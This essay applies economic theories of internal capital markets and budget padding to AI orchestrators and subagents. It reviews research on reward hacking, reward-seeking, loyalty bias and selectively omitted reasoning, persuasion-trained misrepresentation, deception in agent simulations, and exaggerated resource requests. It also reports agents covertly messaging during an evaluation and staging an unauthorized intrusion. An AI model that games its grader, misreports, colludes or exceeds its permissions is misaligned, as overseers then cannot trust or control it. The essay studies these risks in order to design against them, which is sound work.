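Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, examined 165 firms that were conglomerates in 1979. He measured the opportunities in each industry by Tobin's *q*, the market value of companies divided by the replacement cost of their assets. Within manufacturing, conglomerate divisions tended to invest less than stand-alone companies in high-*q* industries and more in low-*q* industries. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned little of the firm's equity, which fits Scharfstein and Stein's model.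 By 1994, only 53 of the 165 firms were still independent and diversified.

Rajan and colleagues studied diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993. They found that firms whose divisions differed more in their opportunities misallocated more capital and were worth less. According to the NBER summary, the average diversified firm was worth 9.6% less than comparable single-business firms.

*Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2013) explains that later work casts strong doubt on that average discount. The economist Belén Villalonga used census data to identify which companies really had a single business, and found that diversified firms traded at a premium. Other researchers traced much of the discount to acquisitions. Diversifying firms tend to buy businesses that are already cheap for their industry, and accounting rules can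 raise the book value of what they buy, which lowers the measured *q*.

The comparisons of investment have a similar weakness, because an industry's *q* may be a poorer measure of opportunities for a conglomerate's division than for an independent company. Maksimovic and Phillips also offer a model in which firms diversify when they are about equally good at two lines of business. Such firms would differ from specialists even if they wasted nothing.

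These objections are stronger against the claim that conglomerates waste capital on average than against the evidence about which ones do. A poor measure of opportunities could make every conglomerate look wasteful, but it wouldn't obviously make those whose managers own little equity look worse than the rest. Scharfstein and Stein also cite a study which found that divisions' investment responded much more to *q* after they left a conglomerate than before. Firms choose which divisions to spin off, though, so this may be weak evidence about the divisions they keep.

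Moving money away from the most productive division can also be sensible. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) models a firm for which raising outside money is expensive. The firm favours the productive division when it has plenty of cash, but when cash runs low, its shareholders do better if it favours the less risky one.

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of chief financial officers at diversified European firms. It received 115 replies, from about 12% of those contacted. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 71% agreed that division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did, and 56% agreed that these managers tried to influence how headquarters allocated capital. Only 11% thought the managers would work harder if their divisions were independent companies,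 so finance chiefs seem to worry more about managers seeking influence than about managers making too little effort.

Many of the finance chiefs also said that their firms spread capital more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. The reason that stood out was the message an allocation sends to people inside and outside the firm, which is a different motive from buying off a manager who might leave. The survey supports the claims that managers seek influence and that firms spread capital too evenly, but it gives less support to the claim that influence seeking causes the even spread.

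### The orchestrator is an agent too

Subagents earn no wage and usually have no outside offer. In the retention constraint, *w* and *g*(*r*) are then both zero, and the constraint holds whatever the subagent receives. The orchestrator can also replace most subagents by starting new instances. So Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism, taken literally, doesn't apply to an ordinary subagent.

It could apply to a subagent that another company supplies and could withdraw to serve a better customer, or to one that has made itself hard to replace, perhaps because it alone holds some of the context the task needs. But the hard-to-replace subagent would also have to be disposed to hold out for a better allocation, and being hard to replace does not create that disposition.

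Scharfstein and Stein's broader conclusion applies more easily to orchestrators. They argue that people in organizations who want something from a colleague tend to offer resources they control in return. At a business school, for example, the person who assigns courses might give the head of recruiting a light teaching load in exchange for hiring a favourite candidate. An orchestrator usually has no cash to offer, so if it ever had to offer something to get a subagent's cooperation, it would have to use tokens, tool access, further tasks or more influence on the final answer.

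The orchestrator also resembles the chief executive in that it allocates resources on somebody else's behalf. Suppose it puts a weight of φ on the principal's results, and some other allocation would bring it a private gain of *b*, such as a higher score in training. It will choose that allocation whenever *b* is greater than φ times the principal's loss. In the example above, the loss was 2.9, so if φ were 0.1, it would choose that allocation for any gain above 0.29.

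Such a gain could arise if a grader rewards answers that look thorough, which gives the orchestrator a reason to favour subagents that write long reports. The orchestrator also has little reason to refuse a request if the principal pays for the tokens and the orchestrator isn't penalized for using them. Training the orchestrator to count costs, as *AOrchestra* does, brings its interests closer to the principal's. Scharfstein and Stein's analysis suggests that this training also limits what subagents can gain from influence, because those gains depend on the allocator losing little from a bad decision.

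An orchestrator can also allocate badly even when it has nothing to gain from doing so. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as chief executives who move capital among business units. Each model first heard from four advisers, such as a finance chief worried about debt and a marketing chief eager to grow. The most common failure across 13 scenarios was moving too little capital, but sometimes a model just followed one adviser. In one scenario, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% of the capital because the marketing chief wanted growth, although this was more than the finance chief considered safe and more than the technology chief thought the growing unit could absorb.

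The models were small or old, and each tried each scenario only once. A single model played the advisers and the chief executive in one pass, so no separate agents were competing for the chief executive's favour. The experiment shows that the models judged conflicting advice poorly, a weakness that real competitors might exploit.

### Loyalty to the supervisor

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether a model's place in an organization changes its advice on investment. They gave eight models from different companies the same facts about a fictional firm and asked how much of a planned investment it should fund. They instructed each model to be objective and consider long-term shareholder value, and varied two sentences that stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

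The models also saw a document saying that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast was $40,000 above this target, and in the other half it was $30,000 below. Cutting a research programme would add $75,000 to this year's income, and postponing a marketing campaign would add $80,000, so either could secure the bonus when the forecast fell short, but would reduce later profits. As a check, some trials instead concerned an equipment purchase that did not affect operating income.

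| Model reports to | Increase in recommended cuts when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| Board | 3.5 percentage points |
| Outside auditor | 4.3 percentage points |

The bonus made no detectable difference to the advice on equipment, but it affected the advice on research and marketing even when the model reported to the board or the auditor. Some of this effect may be a reasonable response to a shortfall in income. For that reason, So and Imas count only the extra response under the chief executive as loyalty. The response under the chief executive is 3.8 points larger than under the auditor (*p* = 0.065 on a one-sided test) and 4.2 points larger than under the board and auditor combined (*p* = 0.027).

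The evidence from those 5,757 trials is modest, but a follow-up with four models strengthens it. All four reported to the chief executive, and the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The shortfall raised cuts by 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the other executive did (*p* = 0.008).

In a second follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value a cut would destroy. The gap between reporting lines grew to 7.8 points, mostly because models reporting to the auditor became more reluctant to cut when the bonus was at risk. Those reporting to the chief executive cut only 0.9 points more. The researchers left out one model with a strong opposite result, and including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

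Under the chief executive, five of the eight models cut significantly more when the bonus was at risk, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight to include both more and less responsive models, so the share affected is weak evidence about models in general. Newer models have also replaced several of the eight.

The models' explanations wouldn't always reveal the problem. In one trial, the model worked out in its reasoning that ending the research programme would secure the bonus, then noted that the bonus shouldn't be the main reason. In its explanation to the chief executive, it recommended ending the programme and mentioned only business risks and short-term returns. So and Imas caution that this doesn't prove concealment, since the explanation was much shorter than the reasoning.

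Scharfstein and Stein's chief executive misallocates capital because she gains from it. The models in So and Imas's experiment gained nothing, but some skewed an investment decision in favour of the person they reported to. An orchestrator that reports to one department head might skew a whole company's computing budget in the same way. A subagent reports to the orchestrator, so it might also slant its reports to suit whatever the orchestrator is scored on. The experiment tested neither case, and its models reported to people.

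Specific instructions helped most. When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not affect the recommendation, the effect of the shortfall fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking the models to identify conflicts for themselves reduced the effect by about a quarter, which could easily be due to chance. Writing the specific instruction requires knowing about the conflict beforehand, which is easier with a bonus in a pay document than with an incentive that an orchestrator picked up in training.

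## Whether training gives subagents a reason to seek allocations

Economic theories of influence assume that people want something for themselves, such as a promotion or a bigger budget. A subagent's closest equivalent to a private interest is the reward its developers use to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. If overstating its needs raises a subagent's score, training will make overstatement more common, even if the model has nothing resembling a desire for more tokens.

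Outsiders often can't tell what the score measures. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed work up to May 2026 and found that Moonshot AI had published the clearest account of training an orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding agents work in teams, but not whether they train the agents to do so. Of the survey's 84 entries, 51 had an identifiable type of reward. Ten of these used a shared reward, 15 used a hybrid, and only four used purely individual rewards. Zhang chose the entries by hand, so the counts are a rough guide to what researchers try.

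### How one exaggeration changes the reward

In the earlier example, subagent A has a productivity of 6 and subagent B has a productivity of 8. The orchestrator divides 100 units between them using A's claim about itself. A developer could train A on its own output, on the team's total, or on A's contribution. A's contribution is the total minus 80, the amount B would produce alone with all 100 units.

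| A claims | A's own output | Team total | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 36 | 100 | 20 |
| 8 | 42.4 | 99.0 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 49.9 | 94.3 | 14.3 |

Training on A's own output would therefore encourage the exaggeration. As the claim grows, the team's total and A's contribution fall by the same amount, so training on either would discourage it.

A hybrid reward might put a weight *w* on A's own output and 1 − *w* on the team's total. A's output then counts in full, because it appears in both parts, while B's output counts only 1 − *w*. A earns the most by claiming 6/(1 − *w*). With a weight of 0.1, that is 6.7, and the principal loses only about 0.1 of the 100. With a weight of 0.5, it is 12. Any weight on individual output therefore rewards some exaggeration, but a small weight does little damage.

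### Frozen subagents

Moonshot AI avoided the question of how to reward subagents by not training them alongside the orchestrator. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents in its agent swarm ran on fixed checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, and only the orchestrator's weights changed. Moonshot AI's stated reasons are that training everything together can be unstable and that credit is hard to divide, since the final answer can be right even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well.

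Liu and colleagues also train only the orchestrator in *E³-Orch*, the system that chooses subagents by their profiles. Zhang's survey includes Puppeteer, another system with a trained orchestrator, among the work on learning how to orchestrate.

A frozen subagent has no reward that influence could raise. The orchestrator can also learn to correct for the subagent's habits. If a subagent always doubles its claims, an orchestrator that learns to halve them will allocate better, and the subagent won't respond by tripling them. The orchestrator is therefore better off than the boss in Powell's model, whose subordinate tilts the evidence because the boss expects it.

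However, freezing a subagent does not remove habits it acquired in earlier training. The deployed subagent may also differ from the frozen one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Coordination* that a developer may train the orchestrator against a frozen checkpoint and then use the updated model in both roles. The orchestrator would then work with subagents whose habits it never learned to correct.

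The orchestrator's own reward also affects how easily a subagent can win resources. Moonshot AI limited its swarm by "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Three subagents that take 10, 10 and 40 steps count as 40 critical steps, the same as three that take 40 each. This limit encourages the orchestrator to work in parallel, but gives it no reason to refuse extra steps to any subagent except the slowest. In *E³-Orch*, the orchestrator's reward compares the later cost of each decision with the cost of alternatives from the same starting point, so granting a padded request would usually lower its reward.

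Moonshot AI's reward also shows that an orchestrator can exploit its own training reward. The developers added a bonus for starting subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything with one agent. But the orchestrator could then collect the bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The developers therefore also rewarded it for subtasks the subagents completed, and gradually reduced both bonuses to zero so that only the quality of the final result counted.

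### A shared team reward

When developers do train subagents, the simplest way to assign credit is to give every agent the team's reward. A then gains nothing by exaggerating. This rule also avoids some of the free-riding that team pay can cause among people, since a subagent doesn't get tired and loses nothing by working hard unless its reward includes a penalty for using tokens.

However, one subagent's behaviour may only slightly affect the team's result. Suppose the team answers 70% of questions correctly when A is honest, and that this rate falls in proportion to the total value of the work. A claim of 12 lowers the rate to about 66%, and a claim of 8 lowers it to 69.3%. Distinguishing the first drop from chance at two standard errors would take about 1,100 attempts with each kind of claim, while the second would take about 34,000. The same noise affects training, so training should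 discourage large exaggerations much sooner than modest ones.

Wu and colleagues tested a shared reward on teams that answer difficult research questions by searching the web. The main agent and its subagents used the same weights. The team made four attempts at each question, and its only team reward was for a correct final answer. All three reinforcement learning methods started from the same model, which had already learned the task from examples. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful to the research.

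| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Everyone, with a shared reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Everyone, with credit for each report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

The shared reward made the subagents' reports worse. A team sometimes succeeds despite a misleading report, and the shared reward then reinforces the behavior that produced the report. A useful report also loses credit when the main agent ignores it. The harmful reports contained confident claims that were false or unsupported, but the subagents were not competing for resources, so the experiment doesn't measure strategic exaggeration. It shows that removing the conflict of interest isn't enough to train subagents to report accurately.

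### Credit for each report

The last row of the table shows results from a rule that adjusts the team's reward for each report. Training algorithms of this kind use an attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the average attempt at the same question. If two of four attempts succeed, the successes have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Before some further scaling, a subagent's credit is as follows:

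| Judge's label for the report | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The judge sees the reference answer, the subagent's assignment, its report and the results of its own searches. It doesn't see the team's final answer, so the team's success or failure can't take credit from a helpful report or give it to a harmful one. An unsupported guess counts as neutral even if it is right, and so does any judgment made with less than 80% confidence.

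A subagent has less opportunity to bluff under this rule than under a reward for sounding useful, but it could still gain from winning extra budget. Suppose the team succeeds half the time, and 30% of a subagent's reports are helpful while the rest are neutral. Its average credit is 0.15. If a larger budget raises the helpful share to 40%, its credit increases unless the team's success rate falls by more than about three percentage points. The subagent gains because a helpful label protects its credit when the team fails, even if it caused the failure by taking resources from others.

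Credit for A's contribution, as in the earlier table, wouldn't have this weakness, because it counts the loss to B. But measuring A's contribution means estimating what the team would have achieved without A. Wu and colleagues instead judge how useful each report is, without estimating its effect on the final answer. In Zhang's survey, only one entry explicitly estimates the difference a single message makes.

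Crediting each report individually also had only a modest practical benefit. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the shared reward, but only one point higher than the starting model's. The improvement in helpful and harmful reports was larger, but those labels come from the same kind of judge that guided the training, so some of the improvement may reflect learning to write reports that such a judge rates well.

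### Credit earned by bidding

A team can also divide credit through bids. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), there is no orchestrator. Agents bid for each turn, and the highest bidder acts. Its bid, a number between 0 and 1, is also the share of the resulting value that it passes back to the previous agent.

If *r* is the reward at turn *t* and *b* is the winning bid, the value at that turn is

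*v*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁*v*ₜ₊₁,

and the agent keeps (1 − *b*ₜ)*v*ₜ. Suppose a miner collects iron and a smith then makes a tool that earns 10. If the smith bid 0.8, it keeps 2 and passes 8 to the miner. If the miner bid 0.5, it keeps 4. A high bid therefore makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it less of the value.

The share an agent keeps trains only its actions. To train the bids, Xu and colleagues return to a turn that two agents competed for, lower the winner's bid so that the other agent acts, and let the task continue. They then train the original winner to prefer whichever bid led to the higher total reward from that turn onward. A bid that takes a turn from a better agent lowers this total, so the training discourages overbidding even though the agent's actions earn private credit.

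Agents could still use their actions to seek influence, because an agent's credit depends on how much the next agent bids. If the next agent earns 10 and bids 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first agent's value rises from 5 to 9, even though the team has produced no more. In principle, training could therefore favour actions that make a situation look more promising to later bidders. Xu and colleagues didn't test for this.

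The results suggest that agents can learn to claim fewer turns. In a Minecraft task that requires wood, then iron, then a finished pickaxe, the wood-gathering agent took about 80% of turns at the 120th step before training and 45% afterwards. The mining agent's share rose from about 10% to 40%. When the agents used their trained actions, replacing their initial bids with trained ones raised the average reward from 27.2 to 41.5, with standard errors of 4.8 and 5.9. The agents were small models, each with a fixed speciality, so the right division of work was probably easier to learn than in an open-ended project.

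### Selection and borrowed habits

A subagent can seem to seek influence even if nobody trained it to seek it. Suppose subagent C completes 70% of its tasks and reports this accurately, while subagent D completes 65% but reports 80%. If the router, the program that assigns requests to subagents, relies on those reports, it will give D more work, even if D's false figure comes from poor judgment. A router that uses independently measured results would choose C.

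*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a similar process among the deployed copies of a model or successive versions of an agent. Copies that take the action people reward survive and multiply. The paper assumes that all copies in a generation face the same conditions, so a line of copies that always behaves the same way risks dying out. For example, if confident reports win 30% of the time and cautious ones win the rest, the fastest-growing line will write confident reports 30% of the time, so selection can preserve a habit that usually fails. The effect should be weaker for a router that handles many different tasks at once, because one kind of report would rarely fail on all of them.

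Ordinary training can spread a habit even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with success. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but a second trait was correlated with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no action displayed it at the start.

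Suppose half of a model's attempts use a confident tone, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the confident share would rise from 50% to 60% in one round. The tone might not have contributed to the success, since a model may sound more confident on questions it understands. But if the model keeps this habit when it works as a subagent, sounding confident could win it resources for tasks it doesn't understand.

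Influence seeking may also come from human writing. Language models learn from text in which people pad budgets, defend their departments and flatter their bosses, and the models may repeat this behaviour when a prompt puts them in a similar role. This could help explain why some of the models So and Imas tested favoured the person they reported to, even though they gained nothing by it. The explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't trace the bias to any part of the models' training.

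### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides more direct evidence about individual rewards. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of the text. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought.

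The researchers then had the original and trained models compete on 1,024 new cases for each task. GPT-4o checked their messages for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain in wins is in percentage points above an even contest.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain in wins | Problem before training | Problem after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
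| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. After training, the measured problem was more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, two training methods and five measures, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts. The gain in persuasion extended from simulated readers to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

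Many of the increases are small. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation also rose when its sales hardly did, so the need to win may not explain the whole change. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding a model for being chosen can make its claims less accurate, even when no one asks for inaccurate claims. Training subagents on an orchestrator's choices among their reports could have the same effect. Unlike El and Zou's audience, which saw only the messages, an orchestrator could ask for the evidence behind a report.

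Competition doesn't always lead to more false statements, though. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could talk freely. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and didn't mention deception or strategy. Deception appeared in 28.7% of messages when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 21.7% when they were competitive and 19.3% when they were mixed.

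Part of the explanation is that competitive agents talked less and hoarded more. They had about four rounds of premeditated deception for every impulsive one, while the aligned agents had roughly the reverse ratio. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the group, the agents sent no deceptive message and withheld information instead. Invented claims became two to seven times more common between the early and late rounds, as resources ran out.

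The results don't contradict each other, because Shi and colleagues varied the goals in the prompt, while El and Zou varied the training. The simulation is evidence against assuming that subagents with a common goal will be honest. It also suggests that counting false messages would underestimate the harm from competition, since an agent can withhold resources or information without sending a false message.

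### Models that reason about their grader

A model can learn to exaggerate without knowing that it is being scored. It can also work out what the grader rewards and act accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the second behaviour reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it expects the grader to catch cheating.

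A reward-seeking subagent could try to influence the orchestrator without having practised this during training. It might treat the orchestrator as a grader and try whatever seemed likely to win approval. If it had a team reward and understood it, the same tendency could make it report honestly.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

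They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, while their response to conflicts between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

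The effect may depend on the model or its training. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same effect. The o3 versions lacked safety training, so their results don't show how often the released o3 would behave this way. Neither study involved subagents or an orchestrator.

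Recent theory gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as training becomes more varied, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a narrow trick helps only where it works. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more variety favours strategies that work across environments. If so, a developer who trains subagents on many kinds of delegation could remove narrow tricks while strengthening a general tendency to please whoever evaluates the work.

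### Whether copies of one model have anything to compete for

The strongest reason to doubt that subagents will behave like rival managers is that many of them are the same model. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out that human employees have private career concerns, so conflicts of interest can grow with the size of a firm. Copies of a model need not have these conflicts, because they share weights, can pass on their complete working state and can pursue a common objective.

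Most subagents also don't last long enough to benefit later from the resources they win. A manager can use a larger budget this year to build a reputation or a bigger department, but a subagent typically stops when it returns its report, and the orchestrator starts a new one for the next task. An instance that understood this and cared about its own future would have little reason to compete for tokens.

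This is a good argument against applying all of organizational economics to subagents, especially when all the copies were trained on a team reward. But training changes the weights, which outlast any one instance. If exaggeration raised the scores of earlier subagents, later ones can have the same habit even though they gain nothing from it.

Subagents with identical weights can also have different aims. An objective such as "get my report accepted" refers to a different report for each copy, so two copies that follow it will compete. Wu and colleagues' agents shared all their weights but behaved differently because they had different instructions and contexts. In other systems, the subagents are different models.

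Imas and colleagues say that copies may coordinate well, but that this still needs testing. They cite research in which teams of language models failed on 41–87% of tasks, for reasons that included conflicting aims, context lost between agents and poor checking. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages during a security evaluation. The agents came to share false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As this incident evidently shows, agents can share an objective that isn't their principal's.

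A shared habit of exaggeration may even go unnoticed for a while. If A and B both double their true productivities, they claim 12 and 16, and the best split based on those claims is still 36 to 64, so the principal loses nothing. But under individual rewards, each copy would still gain by exaggerating more than the other, so training would keep pushing the claims upward. Once both reach the top of the orchestrator's scale, such as a "high" urgency rating, the claims no longer distinguish between them. An orchestrator that trusts them will then split the resources equally, which does little harm in this example but would do much more if the true productivities were far apart.

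## Padded budget requests and overstated results

City governments have long dealt with exaggerated claims on a shared budget. Departments compete for money by telling a central office what they need, and the office decides who gets what. Kavanagh, Dutcher and Corbett (2025), writing for the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), explain that this competition leads departments to play "budget games". According to GFOA's *Budget Games* (2025), the most common is the "padding play", in which a department asks for more than it needs.

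Strong Towns' podcast interview with Kavanagh, *The Keys to a Healthy City Finance Department*, gives the example of a streets department that needs $2.5 million but asks for $2.8 million because it expects the budget office to cut the request. Padding can also be insurance, since a department with a margin can cope when something goes wrong.

Managers in companies do the same with their targets. In *Paying People to Lie*, the economist Michael Jensen (2003) describes how bonuses for meeting a target lead managers to understate what they can achieve. Their superiors know this and exaggerate what is possible in response. Neither side then has a reason to give an accurate figure, although the company needs one to coordinate its work. At one drinks company, a sales executive forecast low demand so that he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region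 ran out of the company's main product during the holidays.

### The padding spiral

An orchestrator that expects padding and cuts every request to compensate penalizes honest subagents. If it cuts requests by 20%, a subagent that needs 80 units can still get them by asking for 100, but one that honestly asks for 80 gets only 64.

The problem grows if the first subagent tries to get some spare budget. Suppose it aims for 88 units, and after each round the orchestrator sets a new cut that would have reduced the last request to 80.

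| Round | Cut | Padded request | Padder receives | Honest subagent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 110 | 88 | 64 |
| 2 | 27% | 121 | 88 | 58 |
| 3 | 34% | 133 | 88 | 53 |

By the tenth round, the padder asks for 259 units and still gets 88, while the honest subagent gets 27. The spiral continues only if both sides adapt, so it would stop with a frozen subagent. Even then, an orchestrator that applied the same cut to everyone would underfund the honest subagent.

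Kavanagh suggests replacing each department's margin with one central reserve, and says that local governments have saved millions of dollars this way. This saves money because departments rarely all need their margins at once. Suppose ten subagents need 80 units each, and each has a 10% chance of needing another 20. If every subagent pads for the bad case, they ask for 1,000 units in total. A central reserve of 60 units covers up to three overruns, so 860 units would be enough about 99% of the time if the overruns are independent. If a website that all ten subagents rely on goes down, the reserve will be far too small.

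A city can also tell each department its budget before the department asks for money. In target-based budgeting, the finance office forecasts revenue and might set aside 90% of it as fixed sums for core services. Departments have no reason to pad their requests for this money, because padding can't change a fixed sum. They compete for the other 10% with specific proposals, which they could still exaggerate. Kavanagh acknowledges that elected officials lose some control, because the departments decide what counts as a core service. An orchestrator that used fixed sums would have a similar problem if a task turned out to be much harder than expected.

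### Models tend to ask for too little

Before an orchestrator cuts requests, it should find out whether its subagents pad them. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models estimate their own needs. The researchers let each model finish a task without a budget limit, then replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible. The tasks included solving box-pushing puzzles, searching the web, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

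In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The models in this experiment had no rivals and gained nothing from a high estimate, so their errors provide a baseline for honest error. Comparing those errors with the same models' requests under competition would help reveal strategic padding. If a subagent needs 80 units and asks for 70, a 20% cut leaves it with 56, which is 24 fewer than it needs.

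The experiments described here don't make that comparison, but models do misreport in other allocation problems. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that match agents to partners based on the preferences they report. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to first choices, an agent can gain by not listing a popular partner first. Agents that misreported often got a partner they liked better and left others worse off. Under another rule, few agents gained by misreporting. The agents knew everyone's preferences, but a subagent asking for tokens usually wouldn't.

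### Pay that ignores the target

Jensen wants firms to keep budgets for planning but stop basing pay on them. In a typical bonus scheme, managers get nothing extra until they reach about 80% of the target, then a lump sum, then more as results improve, up to a limit at about 120%. A manager just below the threshold has a strong reason to pull sales forward from next year, while one with no hope of reaching it may as well push sales into next year. An equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and finished them in a warehouse there, at great expense, to record the sales in time for the bonuses.

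Jensen would make managers' pay rise linearly with results, regardless of the target. If managers get 10 cents for every dollar of profit, a profit of $100 brings them $10 whether the target was $80 or $120. They have no financial reason to argue for a low target, so they can say what they expect.

Some rewards for AI agents have the same kind of threshold. If a coding subagent earns a reward only when all ten tests pass, it gets nothing for passing nine and has an incentive to cheat on the last one. Credit for each test would weaken that incentive, although the subagent would still gain something from every false pass. Jensen likewise warns that straight-line pay still rewards managers who overstate their results, so firms that use it need good controls and heavy penalties.

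A reward that rises in a straight line with output also doesn't stop subagents from competing for the budget. In the earlier example with two subagents, A's reward was its own output, with no target or threshold. A still gained 13.9 by claiming twice its true productivity, because a larger budget raised its output. Removing that motive requires charging subagents for the budget they receive. Jensen's preferred measure of performance, economic profit, includes such a charge for capital.

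A target can encourage lying even when no money depends on it. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma in which people who had just missed a goal lied about their performance 48% of the time when the goal carried a reward and 35% of the time when it didn't. People in a similar position who were told only to do their best lied 15% of the time.

Jensen's estimate of the gains from ending these games is less convincing. He expects productivity to rise by 50–100% in places where they are common, but his main evidence is one worker's records from a machine shop, published in 1952. He also acknowledges a review of more than 500 studies of goal setting, about 90% of which found positive results. He argues that most of those studies would have missed the harm from gaming, which is plausible but doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefits of setting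 goals.

### Refusing some worthwhile tasks

An orchestrator can also limit padding by refusing large budget requests, even when the work would be worth funding. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) shows why a firm might do this. Its model has two kinds of inefficiency. Slack is money a manager receives beyond what the task requires, and rationing is a refusal to fund something that would more than pay for itself. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982) had earlier studied how firms allocate resources when managers have private information.

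Suppose a task is worth 70 units of budget to the principal and needs either 40 or 60, with equal probability. Only the subagent knows which, and it keeps or uses up whatever it doesn't need. If the orchestrator funds any request up to 60, the subagent always asks for 60. If the orchestrator sets a ceiling of 40, the subagent can do the task only when the task needs only 40.

| Rule | Principal's average gain | Average slack | Average loss from refused tasks |
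|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator knows the cost | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund requests up to 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fund requests up to 40 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

With the lower ceiling, the principal misses a gain of 10 half the time but saves 20 the other half. The lower ceiling is better only when the task is worth less than 80. If the task were worth 100, the principal would gain 40 with the ceiling of 60 but only 30 with the ceiling of 40.

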